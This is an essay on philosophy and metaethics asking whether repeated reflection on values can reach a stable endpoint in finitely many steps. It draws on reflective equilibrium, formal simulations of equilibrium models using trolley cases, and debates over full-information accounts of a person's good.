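# Can iterated reflection on values reach a stable endpoint in finite steps?

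## What it would mean for reflection on values to end

Reflecting on values means examining one's own judgments about what is good or right, comparing them with each other and with general principles, and changing the ones that fail the comparison. According to several theories in ethics, people are mistaken about what to value to the extent that their values differ from those they would hold after reflecting under ideal conditions. These theories all assume that reflection has an outcome. That assumption needs a defence, because people can also reflect on the results of their reflection. Someone who has just revised her principles can ask whether the revision was sound, by what standard she judged it sound, and whether she should trust that standard.

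### Theories that rely on an endpoint

According to ideal observer theories, moral truth depends on how an imagined observer would react. Jason Kawall calls Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) perhaps the best-known explicit defence of this view. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. An act is right if such an observer would approve of it. For the theory to work, the observer's reaction must be settled, because if the observer kept having second thoughts, the word "right" would not refer to anything definite.

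Ideal adviser theories replace the spectator with an improved version of the person whose values are in question. Richard Brandt, who began as an ideal observer theorist, later called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts. His account requires a point after which further confrontation with those facts would not change the person's desires. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want, so that version must settle on its advice. For David Lewis, values are what we would be disposed to desire to desire if we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with them, and "fullest possible" suggests a maximum. Michael Smith held that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do,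 and that fully rational people would converge in such desires, so his account requires everyone's reflection to end in the same place.

A different tradition starts from the fit between particular judgments and general rules. Nelson Goodman observed that in logic and induction, we amend a rule when it licenses an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. He thought the resulting agreement was the only justification either could have. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) under the name reflective equilibrium, a state in which particular judgments and general principles fit one another after mutual adjustment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in the wide version, which Rawls preferred, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them, and background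 theories from outside ethics. In this tradition, principles are justified by being part of the endpoint, a state in which everything agrees.

### What failure would cost

How much it matters whether reflection ends depends on whether the endpoint makes certain values correct or is only evidence that they are. Moral realists hold that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them, and some realists, including David Brink, treat reflective equilibrium as evidence of these truths. If reflection never settled, these realists would lose that evidence, but the truths themselves would not change.

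The loss is more serious for the view that Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure, meaning a specified way of improving the person, such as giving them more facts, more time or more coherence. Without "and because", a realist could accept the definition too, since a fully informed person might simply notice an objective value. The subjectivist holds that the output of the procedure makes the thing valuable, so if the procedure yields no output on some question, nothing makes any answer to it right. Carlsmith allows that all idealised agents might share the same attitudes, and the view would still be subjectivist as long as those attitudes explain the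 value.

Subjectivists can reply that if reflection never settles, they lose only the answers that keep changing. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins, and a person's many possible idealised selves may likewise agree on a good deal even if they disagree elsewhere. Carlsmith supposes, for example, that few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks. The reply is fair, but it gives up the hope that every question of value has an answer at the end of reflection. Rawls avoided the dispute by describing reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no objective moral truths.

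### A model of repeated reflection

Let a *state*, written s, contain everything that a reflection step can read or change: the person's judgments, principles, standards and memory. A *reflection step*, written f, is one revision of the person's values and standards. It takes a state and returns the next one, so that reflection starting from s runs through the sequence

s, f(s), f(f(s)), f(f(f(s))), …

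with fⁿ(s) standing for the state after n steps. The standards belong to the state, so f can remain the same function while the person's standards change: each step reads the current standards and applies them, to themselves if need be. Outside influences need a place as well. If a cup of coffee or the next book on the pile affects a revision, the coffee or the book has to count as part of the state, or else the present state would not determine the next.

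A *verdict* is the part of the state that answers a question of value, such as which of two acts is better. A *fixed point* is a state s that another step of reflection leaves unchanged, so f(s) = s. Reflection *terminates* if it reaches a fixed point after finitely many steps, meaning that fⁿ⁺¹(s) = fⁿ(s) for some n, and further reflection changes nothing.

A person's verdict can stop changing even if her reflection never ends. She may condemn a certain betrayal for the rest of her life while she accumulates memories and her reasons for condemning it shift. That would be enough for a theory that requires only an answer from the idealised person, but not for Rawls, who wants the judgments and the principles behind them to agree.

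The sequence can behave in several ways, and ordinary life offers a case of each.

**Reflection reaches a fixed point** when another round changes nothing. *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, an essay by Scott Alexander (writing as Yvain), describes a man named Bob who thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Asked separately about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, Bob says five years. When he sees the two answers together, he will most likely attribute them to prejudice and give the larger theft the longer sentence. If the new answers don't conflict with his other views, Bob has finished reflecting after one step.

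**Reflection can approach a limit without ever reaching it.** A donor gives 80 percent of her charity budget to local causes and feels drawn towards 60. Wary of sudden changes, she moves half of the remaining distance each year, to 70, then 65, then 62.5. After n years the gap is 20/2ⁿ percentage points, which is less than one point after five years but never zero. Throughout, she still judges that local causes deserve more than half.

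**Reflection could cycle through the same states.** Carlsmith describes a woman, Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If each step of her reflection replaces the planned city with one she prefers, she moves from Los Angeles to San Francisco, then to New York, then back to Los Angeles, and so on. In the original example, she notices how much money she loses by trading tickets and drops one of the preferences. She can escape the cycle if she remembers the earlier rounds, because she is then in a new state when she returns to the Los Angeles plan and may choose differently.

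**It changes forever without a pattern.** A reader might choose each book because of the last one and change her convictions with every book, never settling near any outlook or returning exactly to an old one. These changes may seem random but still follow precise rules, which is how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz describes chaos in *The Essence of Chaos* (2005).

Endless change can also be orderly, as when each step adds a distinction to a moral code and removes none. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, gave a reason to expect some form of endless change. If values are adaptations to an environment that includes other people and their culture, they will keep changing for as long as the environment does. No society so far has arrived at a final set of values. The argument applies most directly to reflection that responds to changes in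 the world, and has less force against a theory that asks what a person would conclude if the world stopped changing.

### Five questions about the endpoint

The question of whether reflection "converges" can mean at least five things: whether an endpoint exists, whether reflection reaches it in finitely many steps, whether anyone can tell that it has been reached, whether it is unique, and whether it deserves authority. These questions can have different answers.

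Saying that an endpoint exists can mean either that the function f has a fixed point somewhere or that the sequence starting from this particular person leads to one. Francene's way of choosing has a fixed point, because she would keep New York as her plan if she ranked New York above San Francisco and San Francisco above Los Angeles. With her actual preferences, she cycles between plans and never reaches that point. Theories of idealised value need the second kind of existence, and there is little evidence about whether it holds for real people. In January 2013 a commenter in an open thread on the forum LessWrong remarked that nobody yet knew whether any given human's moral judgments would settle into a stable and coherent set, even over unlimited time. A person's conclusions might keep changing as she went back over arguments she had already considered. Quick successes such as Bob's do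 not answer this question, since they concern only two judgments out of thousands, and nobody has been able to reflect for an unlimited time.

Even if an endpoint exists, reflection may not reach it in finitely many steps, as with the donor and her shrinking gap. Rawls's ideal of wide reflective equilibrium asks a person to consider every principle to which her judgments might plausibly conform, with all the relevant arguments, and he thought it "doubtful whether one can ever reach this state". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this work may keep growing, because an argument against a principle prompts variants of the principle, and the variants attract arguments of their own.

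In the model, anyone who could inspect a whole state would know that reflection had ended after seeing one step leave it unchanged, because a function that returns s when given s will do so every time. People can't make this check, because they see only a small part of their own minds. According to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, they stop when their morality looks consistent to them and they no longer feel an urge to change it, but a lull in which no troubling argument happens to come up feels the same. Watching a single verdict is no more reliable, since it may stay the same for a thousand steps and then change at the next because the rest of the state kept changing.

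This difference is easy to miss in the usual vocabulary. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium calls it the "end-point of a deliberative process" but grants that it need not be stable, since new elements may upset it. Philosophers often use the term for such a temporary agreement, while many writers on LessWrong mean the state that would survive every argument. Only the lasting state is a fixed point in the model's sense. Rawls uses "provisional fixed points" differently, for the firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, that reflection starts from and may overturn.

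Uniqueness is about whether reflection has one endpoint or several. A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. Other systems have several resting places, and the Santa Fe Institute describes the set of starting points that lead to the same final state as a basin of attraction. Rawls conceded that even one person might have more than one equilibrium, depending on their initial judgments and the course their reflection takes. There is some evidence for this path dependence. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A single endpoint for everyone seems even less likely. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a formal model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium,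 but found it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a small number of them. A theorist might still rank the endpoints. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* raises the possibility that, of the many series of arguments that lead to stable views, one would best satisfy everyone's preferences about how to theorise.

Reflection on values can end without having a unique endpoint, though writers easily mistake the lack of a unique endpoint for the lack of any. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes one possibility in which reflection converges for each individual, who can then call the result her real values, and another in which it is "divergent", so that the outcome depends on whether she drank a cup of coffee beforehand or which argument she met first. In the divergent case, her reflection might still end every time, but with different values. Her problem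 would then be having too many endpoints, which a proof that reflection always terminates would not solve.

An endpoint could pass all of these tests and still give no one a reason to accept it. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives the example of a person who must reconcile a concern for preserving human cultures with a concern for individual freedom. She can make the task much easier at any moment by dropping one of the two values. The dropped value is unlikely to return, and the simpler outlook is stable, so errors in reflection tend to end it early. The person's approval of how she reached the endpoint doesn't help much either. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could come to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. He also imagines an idea so seductive that every version of a person would adopt it on the way to full information,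 in which case every path would lead to the same values even though those values might be wrong.

A realist can say what it means for a stable endpoint to be wrong, because she believes there is a truth about values that it could fail to match. A subjectivist has to base the objection on somebody's attitudes. These can be the attitudes a person has now, since at the endpoint she would have no doubts left that could change her mind. Carlsmith's example is an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. He can predict exactly what he would think afterwards, but he still has to decide whether to read it.

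## Reflection over a fixed, finite stock of judgments

Reflection is easiest to analyse when a person has a fixed, finite number of questions to settle. Suppose her moral outlook concerns n sentences, such as "lying is always wrong", and she accepts, rejects or leaves open each of them. She then has 3ⁿ possible positions, which is 2,187 for seven sentences and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty.

If a person has m possible states and her current state always determines the next, she must repeat a state within m steps. From then on she does what she did after the first visit, so her reflection can't change forever without a pattern or keep approaching a limit it never reaches. It must either stay at a fixed point or cycle. Francene, for example, has only three holiday plans to choose from, but she cycles through them without settling on one because her preferences are circular.

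If every change raises the same score, a person can never return to an earlier state, because that state would have to score higher than itself. With finitely many states, she must eventually stop. No such score exists for Francene, because each city would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first. This argument works only if the number of states is finite. The donor who halves the distance to her target every year never runs out of improvements, because there are infinitely many budgets between 80 and 60 percent.

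### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium are too loose to check against these conditions. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the idea into a procedure that a computer can run. The procedure starts with a pool of n sentences and their negations, and a list of valid arguments that connect them. Both the pool and the list stay fixed during reflection.

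The agent's state has two parts. Her commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept a sentence and its negation together, but her commitments may contradict one another in less obvious ways. Her theory, T, is a set of principles from the same pool, and it must be fully consistent. An achievement function, Z, scores each pair of commitments and theory by a weighted sum:

Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

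The weights are constants that add up to 1, and each of the three measures is at most 1:

- Account, A = 1 − (d/n)², measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The number d adds a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view on.
- Systematicity, S = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², is high when k principles imply a large number of sentences, m, counting the principles themselves. An empty theory scores 0.
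- Faithfulness, F = 1 − (e/n)², measures how far the agent has kept to her initial commitments, C₀. The number e counts the ones she has since denied or dropped. New commitments cost nothing.

A reflection step consists of two revisions. The agent first holds her commitments fixed and searches all consistent theories for the one that gives the highest Z. Then she holds that theory fixed and searches all permissible sets of commitments in the same way. She repeats this until a whole step changes nothing.

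Beisbart and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a fixed point. Neither revision can lower Z, and there are finitely many states, so an agent who never settled would have to return to a state she had left. Z would then have to stay constant throughout the cycle, which they argue is possible only if nothing changed.

That last claim depends on how the agent handles ties. If she could swap one theory for another that scored equally well, she might alternate between them forever without lowering Z. The model prevents this by having her keep her current theory if it is among the best available. Otherwise, she draws one of the best at random. The same rule applies to commitments, so she changes something only for a strictly higher score. Because of the random draws, a state doesn't always determine its successor. But every change raises the score, so she can't return to an earlier state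 whatever the draws, and the proof still holds.

The score also limits how long reflection can take. Once the agent has found the best theory for her commitments, she has the highest score that those commitments allow. She gives them up only for a higher score, so she never returns to them. She therefore revises her commitments at most 3ⁿ − 1 times.

### A trolley case from start to finish

A small example shows the procedure at work. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, takes four sentences from the philosophical debate about trolley cases, thought experiments in which someone can save five people at the cost of one life:

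- s₁: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
- s₂: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- s₃: A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- s₄: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The agent begins by accepting s₁, s₂ and s₃ and has no view on s₄, a principle that implies s₁ and s₃ but contradicts s₂. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel reports the endpoint, and the intermediate scores come from the formulas above.

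In the first revision, the agent looks for the best theory. A theory with s₄ as its only principle contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence she has no view on, so d is 1.3 and A is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. S is 1 because the theory has a single principle, and F is 1 because she hasn't changed any commitments yet. Z is about 0.942. The best alternative is to adopt her three commitments as principles. That theory fits them almost perfectly, but its systematicity is only 0.75 and its total about 0.909, so she chooses s₄.

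She then revises her commitments to fit the theory, accepting s₄ and rejecting s₂. Faithfulness falls to about 0.938 because she has denied one of her four possible starting views, but the theory now accounts for everything she believes.

| Revision | Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃ | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Commitments | s₄ | s₁, not s₂, s₃, s₄ | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
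| Both again | no change | no change | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She could have kept s₂ as an exception to her principle, but that would have scored only 0.966. The next step brings no improvement, so her reflection ends there. She gave up the view that a bystander may divert the trolley after one change of theory and one change of commitments. Whether this is progress depends on whether a simpler theory was worth the loss of that judgment, which the weights determined before she began.

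### Fixed points that are not the best state

The agent in this example was lucky to end in the highest-scoring state. Freivogel also tried weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in his simulations, and with these she ends in a different state, given the same four sentences. Systematicity now counts for less, so the theory with three principles scores 0.946 against 0.926 for s₄. She adopts it, adds the rejection of s₄ to her commitments, and stops at a score of 0.95, even though she would score 0.994 if she accepted s₄ and rejected s₂.

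She can't get there because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at once, and the procedure lets her revise only one at a time. Changing only her theory would lower her score to 0.825, and changing only her commitments would lower it to 0.769. Every revision open to her would lower her score, so she is at a fixed point, but not at what Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum, a state with the highest score available for those initial commitments.

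Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "full RE (reflective equilibrium) state" for a global optimum in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. A global optimum can fail this test because a better fit may require giving up too much simplicity or faithfulness. In one set of simulations with seven sentences, they tried 500 random sets of initial commitments. 95 percent of the fixed points were global optima, and 75 percent of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

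Those tests all used the same small network of arguments. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examined 576,000 setups. They randomly generated 200 networks over six to nine sentences and combined each with 20 sets of initial commitments, 36 choices of weights and four versions of the model. In the original version, 76 percent of the fixed points were global optima, and an agent could reach 49 percent of the global optima from her initial commitments. Beisbart and colleagues had proved that every global optimum is reachable from some starting point, but their proof starts the agent with the optimal commitments.

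People don't usually reconsider every possible outlook before changing their minds, so two of the four versions let the agent change her attitude to only one sentence in each revision. The rising-score argument still applies, since she moves only when she finds an improvement, but she is more likely to get stuck short of a global optimum. With the original scoring formulas, only 33 percent of these piecemeal agents' fixed points were global optima, and the share fell as the number of sentences grew. Piecemeal agents also took longer, whereas Freivogel and Cacean report that agents who searched all the alternatives often revised their commitments only once.

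Freivogel and Cacean interrupted any run that exceeded 100 revisions or split into more than 400 branches because of ties, so 2,765 setups have no result. This doesn't contradict the proof that runs eventually end, because the proof doesn't guarantee that they end within those limits.

The search becomes enormous with a realistic number of sentences. A reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article "Turning the Trolley" has 25 sentences, and Freivogel and Cacean calculate that an agent who searched all the alternatives would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments for each revision. She would need the same search to confirm that she had finished, because a state is a fixed point only if no alternative is better.

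### Different people, different endpoints

The best-known complaint about reflective equilibrium is that it leads different people to different conclusions. Freivogel traces this no-convergence objection to early replies to Rawls, including one by Peter Singer in 1974. Critics such as Singer and Richard Brandt argued that the method is too conservative to remove people's initial differences. Brandt added that it offers no way to resolve their disagreements. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath concluded in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anyone's views. They granted for the sake of argument that a person with a given starting point would reach a single endpoint, but denied that people with different starting points would agree.

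Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether the charge of conservatism holds depends on the weights. An agent who cares only about faithfulness starts at a fixed point and never moves. But the agent in the trolley example, whose weight on faithfulness was 0.10, gave up one of her initial judgments.

Kelly and McGrath may have granted too much about the single person. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent accepts five sentences, s₃ to s₇, and can choose between two principles. The first implies s₃, s₄ and s₅ and rules out s₆, while the second implies s₅, s₆ and s₇ and rules out s₄. The principles are inconsistent with each other but fit her commitments equally well. In the run the paper describes, she first adopts the second principle together with s₃. She then drops s₃ from her theory because the theory is simpler without it, and finally drops it from her commitments because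 the theory no longer supports it. A different random draw at the start would have led her to the first principle by a mirror-image route. Both endpoints are full equilibria, so her initial judgments, weights and arguments together don't determine whether she ends up accepting or rejecting s₄.

To find out how common this is, Freivogel generated 13,000 networks of arguments over seven sentences and gave each one two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 setups. When a tie allowed several choices, he followed all of them.

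| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many setups led to at least one full equilibrium? | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| How many of those led to exactly one? | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| When both agents in a pair had exactly one, how often was it the same? | 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |

A single person's reflection therefore had a unique result in most of the cases that reached a full equilibrium, while two people with different starting points usually ended up disagreeing. These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Freivogel chose the weights because they tended to produce full equilibria, and he left the other 12,379 setups out of the comparison. Over a much wider range of weights, Freivogel and Cacean found more than one global optimum in 62 percent of the setups that used the original scoring formulas.

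Freivogel also looked for partial agreement, a less demanding standard than full agreement. Two outlooks are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Only 7 percent of the paired starting positions were compatible, compared with 31 percent of the paired endpoints. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. But reflection also made 17 percent of the compatible starting pairs incompatible. This happened when any theory that covered both people's judgments was unattractively complicated. Each person then preferred a simpler theory of her own, and the two simpler theories contradicted each other.

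Some critics go further and suspect that reflective equilibrium could justify almost anything. Freivogel tested this on 30 networks by starting an agent from each of the 2,186 possible positions. In each network, a median of 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, and these reached a median of only 22 different equilibria. Even so, in all 30 networks, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other. The results were far more restrictive for a single starting position. Only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations produced a set of endpoints in which every sentence was accepted at least once and rejected at least once.

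Defenders of the method usually respond by accepting several equilibria as justified. Freivogel recommends this pluralism, and the results fit Michael DePaul's expectation that wide reflection would lead people to a small number of significantly different moral views. Pluralism is reasonable for someone who thinks that what is valuable for a person depends on her own starting point, but Michael Smith can't accept it because his theory requires all fully rational people to converge.

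Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations give even less reason to expect convergence. Agents with the same starting point can diverge if they handle conflicts between principles and particular cases differently. To limit the divergence, Baumgaertner and Lassiter had to make the agents alike in many ways, including their intuitions about cases, initial principles and rules for revising them, and some still diverged. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that real communities reach agreement partly because their members influence one another. Freivogel likewise argues that people who discover that others have reached a very different equilibrium should treat this as a reason to reconsider. His agents never meet, so his simulations leave open whether such encounters would produce agreement or further division.

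### What happens when a new sentence arrives

The proof that reflection terminates compares every state by the same score. It therefore assumes that whatever determines the score stays fixed: the initial commitments, the weights, and the pool of sentences with the arguments between them.

Reflection still terminates if the agent measures faithfulness against her latest commitments instead of her original ones, although she can then drift further from where she began. Keeping her latest commitments gives her the maximum score for faithfulness, so she changes them only if the change improves account. The weighted sum of account and systematicity still rises with every change. But reflection may never terminate if something outside the process keeps altering the judgments she is supposed to be faithful to. If her starting judgments changed with her mood every morning, a state could lose its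 advantage overnight and regain it a day later, and she could alternate between two outlooks forever. The same can happen if she revises the weights during reflection.

The least realistic assumption is that the pool of sentences is closed. Beisbart and colleagues model narrow reflective equilibrium, which leaves out the background theories Rawls wanted a person to consider. They point out that the list of arguments could include such theories, but the theories would then be fixed too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method requires people to be ready to revise their beliefs at all levels. New arguments can also introduce distinctions nobody had thought of.

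Suppose the agent in the trolley example has settled on s₄ with the original weights, and someone then suggests a new principle:

- s₅: A person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, but must not create a new threat to anyone.

This principle implies s₁, s₂ and s₃, since the judge and the man on the bridge would each create a new threat, while the bystander at the switch only redirects one. It is therefore incompatible with s₄. Her old state is no longer a fixed point, because s₄ now implies the rejection of s₅, and she hasn't accepted that rejection.

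The outcome depends on where she resumes. If she restarts from her three original judgments with all five sentences, s₅ scores 0.992 as a theory and s₄ only 0.944. She adopts s₅, rejects s₄, and ends with a score of exactly 1, the highest possible. She again believes that the bystander may divert the trolley. If she instead continues from the state she had reached, she has already rejected s₂ and accepted s₄. As a theory for those commitments, s₄ scores 0.994 and s₅ only 0.880, so she keeps s₄, adds the rejection of s₅, and stops with a score of 0.996.

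With five sentences the pool is still finite, so reflection terminates in both cases, and it would still terminate if a sixth or seventh were added. The proof no longer guarantees a final endpoint if new sentences never stop arriving, or if each step adds a memory that later steps can use, because the number of possible states is then unlimited. But even one added sentence can make the endpoint depend on when it arrives. The agent who heard of s₅ before settling on s₄ thinks the bystander is permitted to divert the trolley, while the agent who heard of it afterwards thinks he is not, although both began with the same judgments and weights.

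## What new information can settle, and what it cannot

The trolley agent's view stopped being a fixed point when someone suggested a sentence she had never considered. One remedy would be to wait until nothing new can turn up. Someone who knows every fact, and knows vividly what each of her possible lives would be like, might be expected to stop changing her values.

Full-information theories of a person's good rely on this idea. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces them to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who know two options well which one they prefer. He argues that the information is meant to give a person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Loeb (1995), a critic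 of these theories, attributes their appeal to the way people separate their beliefs from their motives, supposing that perfect knowledge would give everyone the same beliefs but leave each person's motives intact.

Reflection can end in this way only if a person can take in all the facts and those facts then settle what she wants. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

### Whether anyone could finish learning

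Sobel defended the perfect forecast fifteen years after doubting, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that anyone could have one. To know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, for example, a person would have to experience them all, but after one of them, none of the others could be her first.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern describes the solutions to this problem that Sobel considered. An adviser could learn about the possible lives without living them, but she might then miss what only experience can teach. If she lived them in turn and remembered each one, her memories of adventurous lives would change what a sheltered life was like, so she would no longer be judging the life she was meant to judge. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she could judge every life from within, but her judgments might conflict, and she would still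 need a way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Kurt Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains it by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice between ways of life. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the same tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that the adviser's wishes would carry any authority. The adviser needs empathy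 to understand how a blunt person's remarks hurt her friends, but the blunt person may lack empathy and not care what an empathetic version of herself would want.

Defenders have several replies. According to Gwern, Stephen Campbell proposed that the adviser compare lives two at a time and award points, which would make the ranking accurate enough, if not perfectly precise. This procedure must end if the list of lives is finite. A hundred lives, for example, require only 4,950 comparisons. It may still end in a tie, as it would for Francene's three cities if each win earned one point, since each city would have one point. Anton Tupa denied that the adviser must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Beaulieu's thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so that an adviser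 who starts from her motives also starts from the kind of person she hopes to become.

Gwern replies that the adviser need not be infallible, because any agent with any moral theory will get some cases wrong. That is reasonable if the adviser is only a source of evidence. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks the adviser's preferences make things good, since a faulty forecast would then help determine what is good. Sobel conceded in 2009 that an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast.

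Rosati's arguments concern a person who knows all there is to know. Norlin suggests that "full information" could instead mean everything the person is capable of knowing, which a finite mind can reach. But two people with the same capacity could fill it with different facts, and nothing in the revised definition determines which facts those should be. Limiting the facts to those available at the time doesn't solve the problem either. Loeb objected, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the science of her day. Her reflection might end, but it would have reached a different endpoint a century later.

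### The order and manner of learning

Even a person who took in all the facts might respond differently depending on how they were presented. Velleman (1988) made this point in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, noting that the same facts can come in different forms, such as words, pictures or diagrams. He was criticizing Brandt's test of vivid exposure to the facts. In one of Brandt's examples, which Velleman discusses, a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles asks whether he would still prefer the new post after such exposure. If photographs of the coast would leave him eager to go and a table of commuting times would not, the facts about Los Angeles don't determine the answer by themselves.

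Carlsmith raises the same problem about order. A person who eventually learns every fact, reads every novel and has every experience on some list may end up with very different values depending on which came first. He notes that ordinary lives often go like this. A man who happens to meet a woman who loves the Stoics may end up reading Seneca and spending his evenings with libertarians.

This can happen even if every experience has a fixed and predictable effect. Suppose a person's concern for animals is a number between 0 and 1, and she starts at 0.5. A visit to a slaughterhouse moves her halfway towards 1, and a season with a family that lives by herding moves her halfway towards 0. If she visits the slaughterhouse first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she has the same two experiences in the reverse order, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Her concern doesn't settle if she keeps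 alternating between the two experiences, because it gets ever closer to two thirds after each slaughterhouse visit and one third after each stay with the herders.

The order in which someone learns things doesn't always affect where she ends up. If she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, she ends with the same probabilities whatever order the evidence arrives in. Order matters when something she learns changes how she will respond to what comes later, and experiences that shape values often have this effect.

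One reply is to design the process so that order has no effect. In his 2009 paper, Sobel describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, and the organisers vary the order. This works for ice cream because the effect of one spoonful wears off. It doesn't work for first kisses, as Sobel's own example shows, or for a novel that changes how a person reads every later one. Another reply is to run through many orders and keep only the conclusions that all of them produce. That leaves the other questions unanswered, which some subjectivists are willing to accept.

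It is unknown how much order matters for a fully informed person. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1983 survey experiment in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. But the participants had ordinary memories and little time, and someone who could recall every argument perfectly might be less easily swayed.

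### Conflicts that facts leave open

Two of Carlsmith's examples show that new information can settle a question by correcting a factual mistake, but may not resolve a conflict among moral beliefs. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he learned this one fact. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs can't all be true. Giovanni could know the price of the suit and the name of the child and still not know which belief to give up. Carlsmith stipulates that he would drop the third, but that depends on Giovanni's dispositions, and someone else with the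 same facts could drop the second.

According to a view associated with David Hume, no fact about the world can determine what a person should want for its own sake. Carlsmith concludes from this that if partial knowledge can't resolve a conflict between two things someone values for their own sake, complete knowledge can't either. She would still have to choose between them, and there would be no further information to wait for.

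The Humean point concerns what facts can justify, but learning facts can also change what a person wants. Someone torn between ambition and family might vividly imagine her old age and find that the ambition has gone. Sobel counts such impressions among the facts, because the forecast he has in mind is, in Sidgwick's phrase, "emotional as well as intellectual". Subjectivists need only claim that full information would lead her to a stable set of desires, even if it doesn't logically require them. The Humean point therefore leaves open whether fully informed reflection ends. If it does, where it ends depends partly on her dispositions, and a person with different dispositions could learn the same things and end elsewhere.

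Why should information have a privileged place in the process? David Enoch argued in 2005 that we have good reason to charge a watch's battery only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading made it the time, any reading would be correct. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, improving those desires seems pointless. Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing itself. On this answer, she also needs to know less, because an accurate picture of the options she is comparing is enough. Sobel notes that David Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination and Bernard Williams only for the absence of false beliefs. Someone choosing between two ice creams doesn't need to know about the far side of the moon, but it is harder to say in advance which facts are relevant to a choice between two ways of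 life.

### Reflection without new input

Now suppose a person has stopped learning and can only work with what she already has. Sobel, Rosati, Velleman and Carlsmith wrote about values, but the mathematics that follows is standard theory about strings and probabilities. It applies to values only if a program could, in principle, carry out each reflection step.

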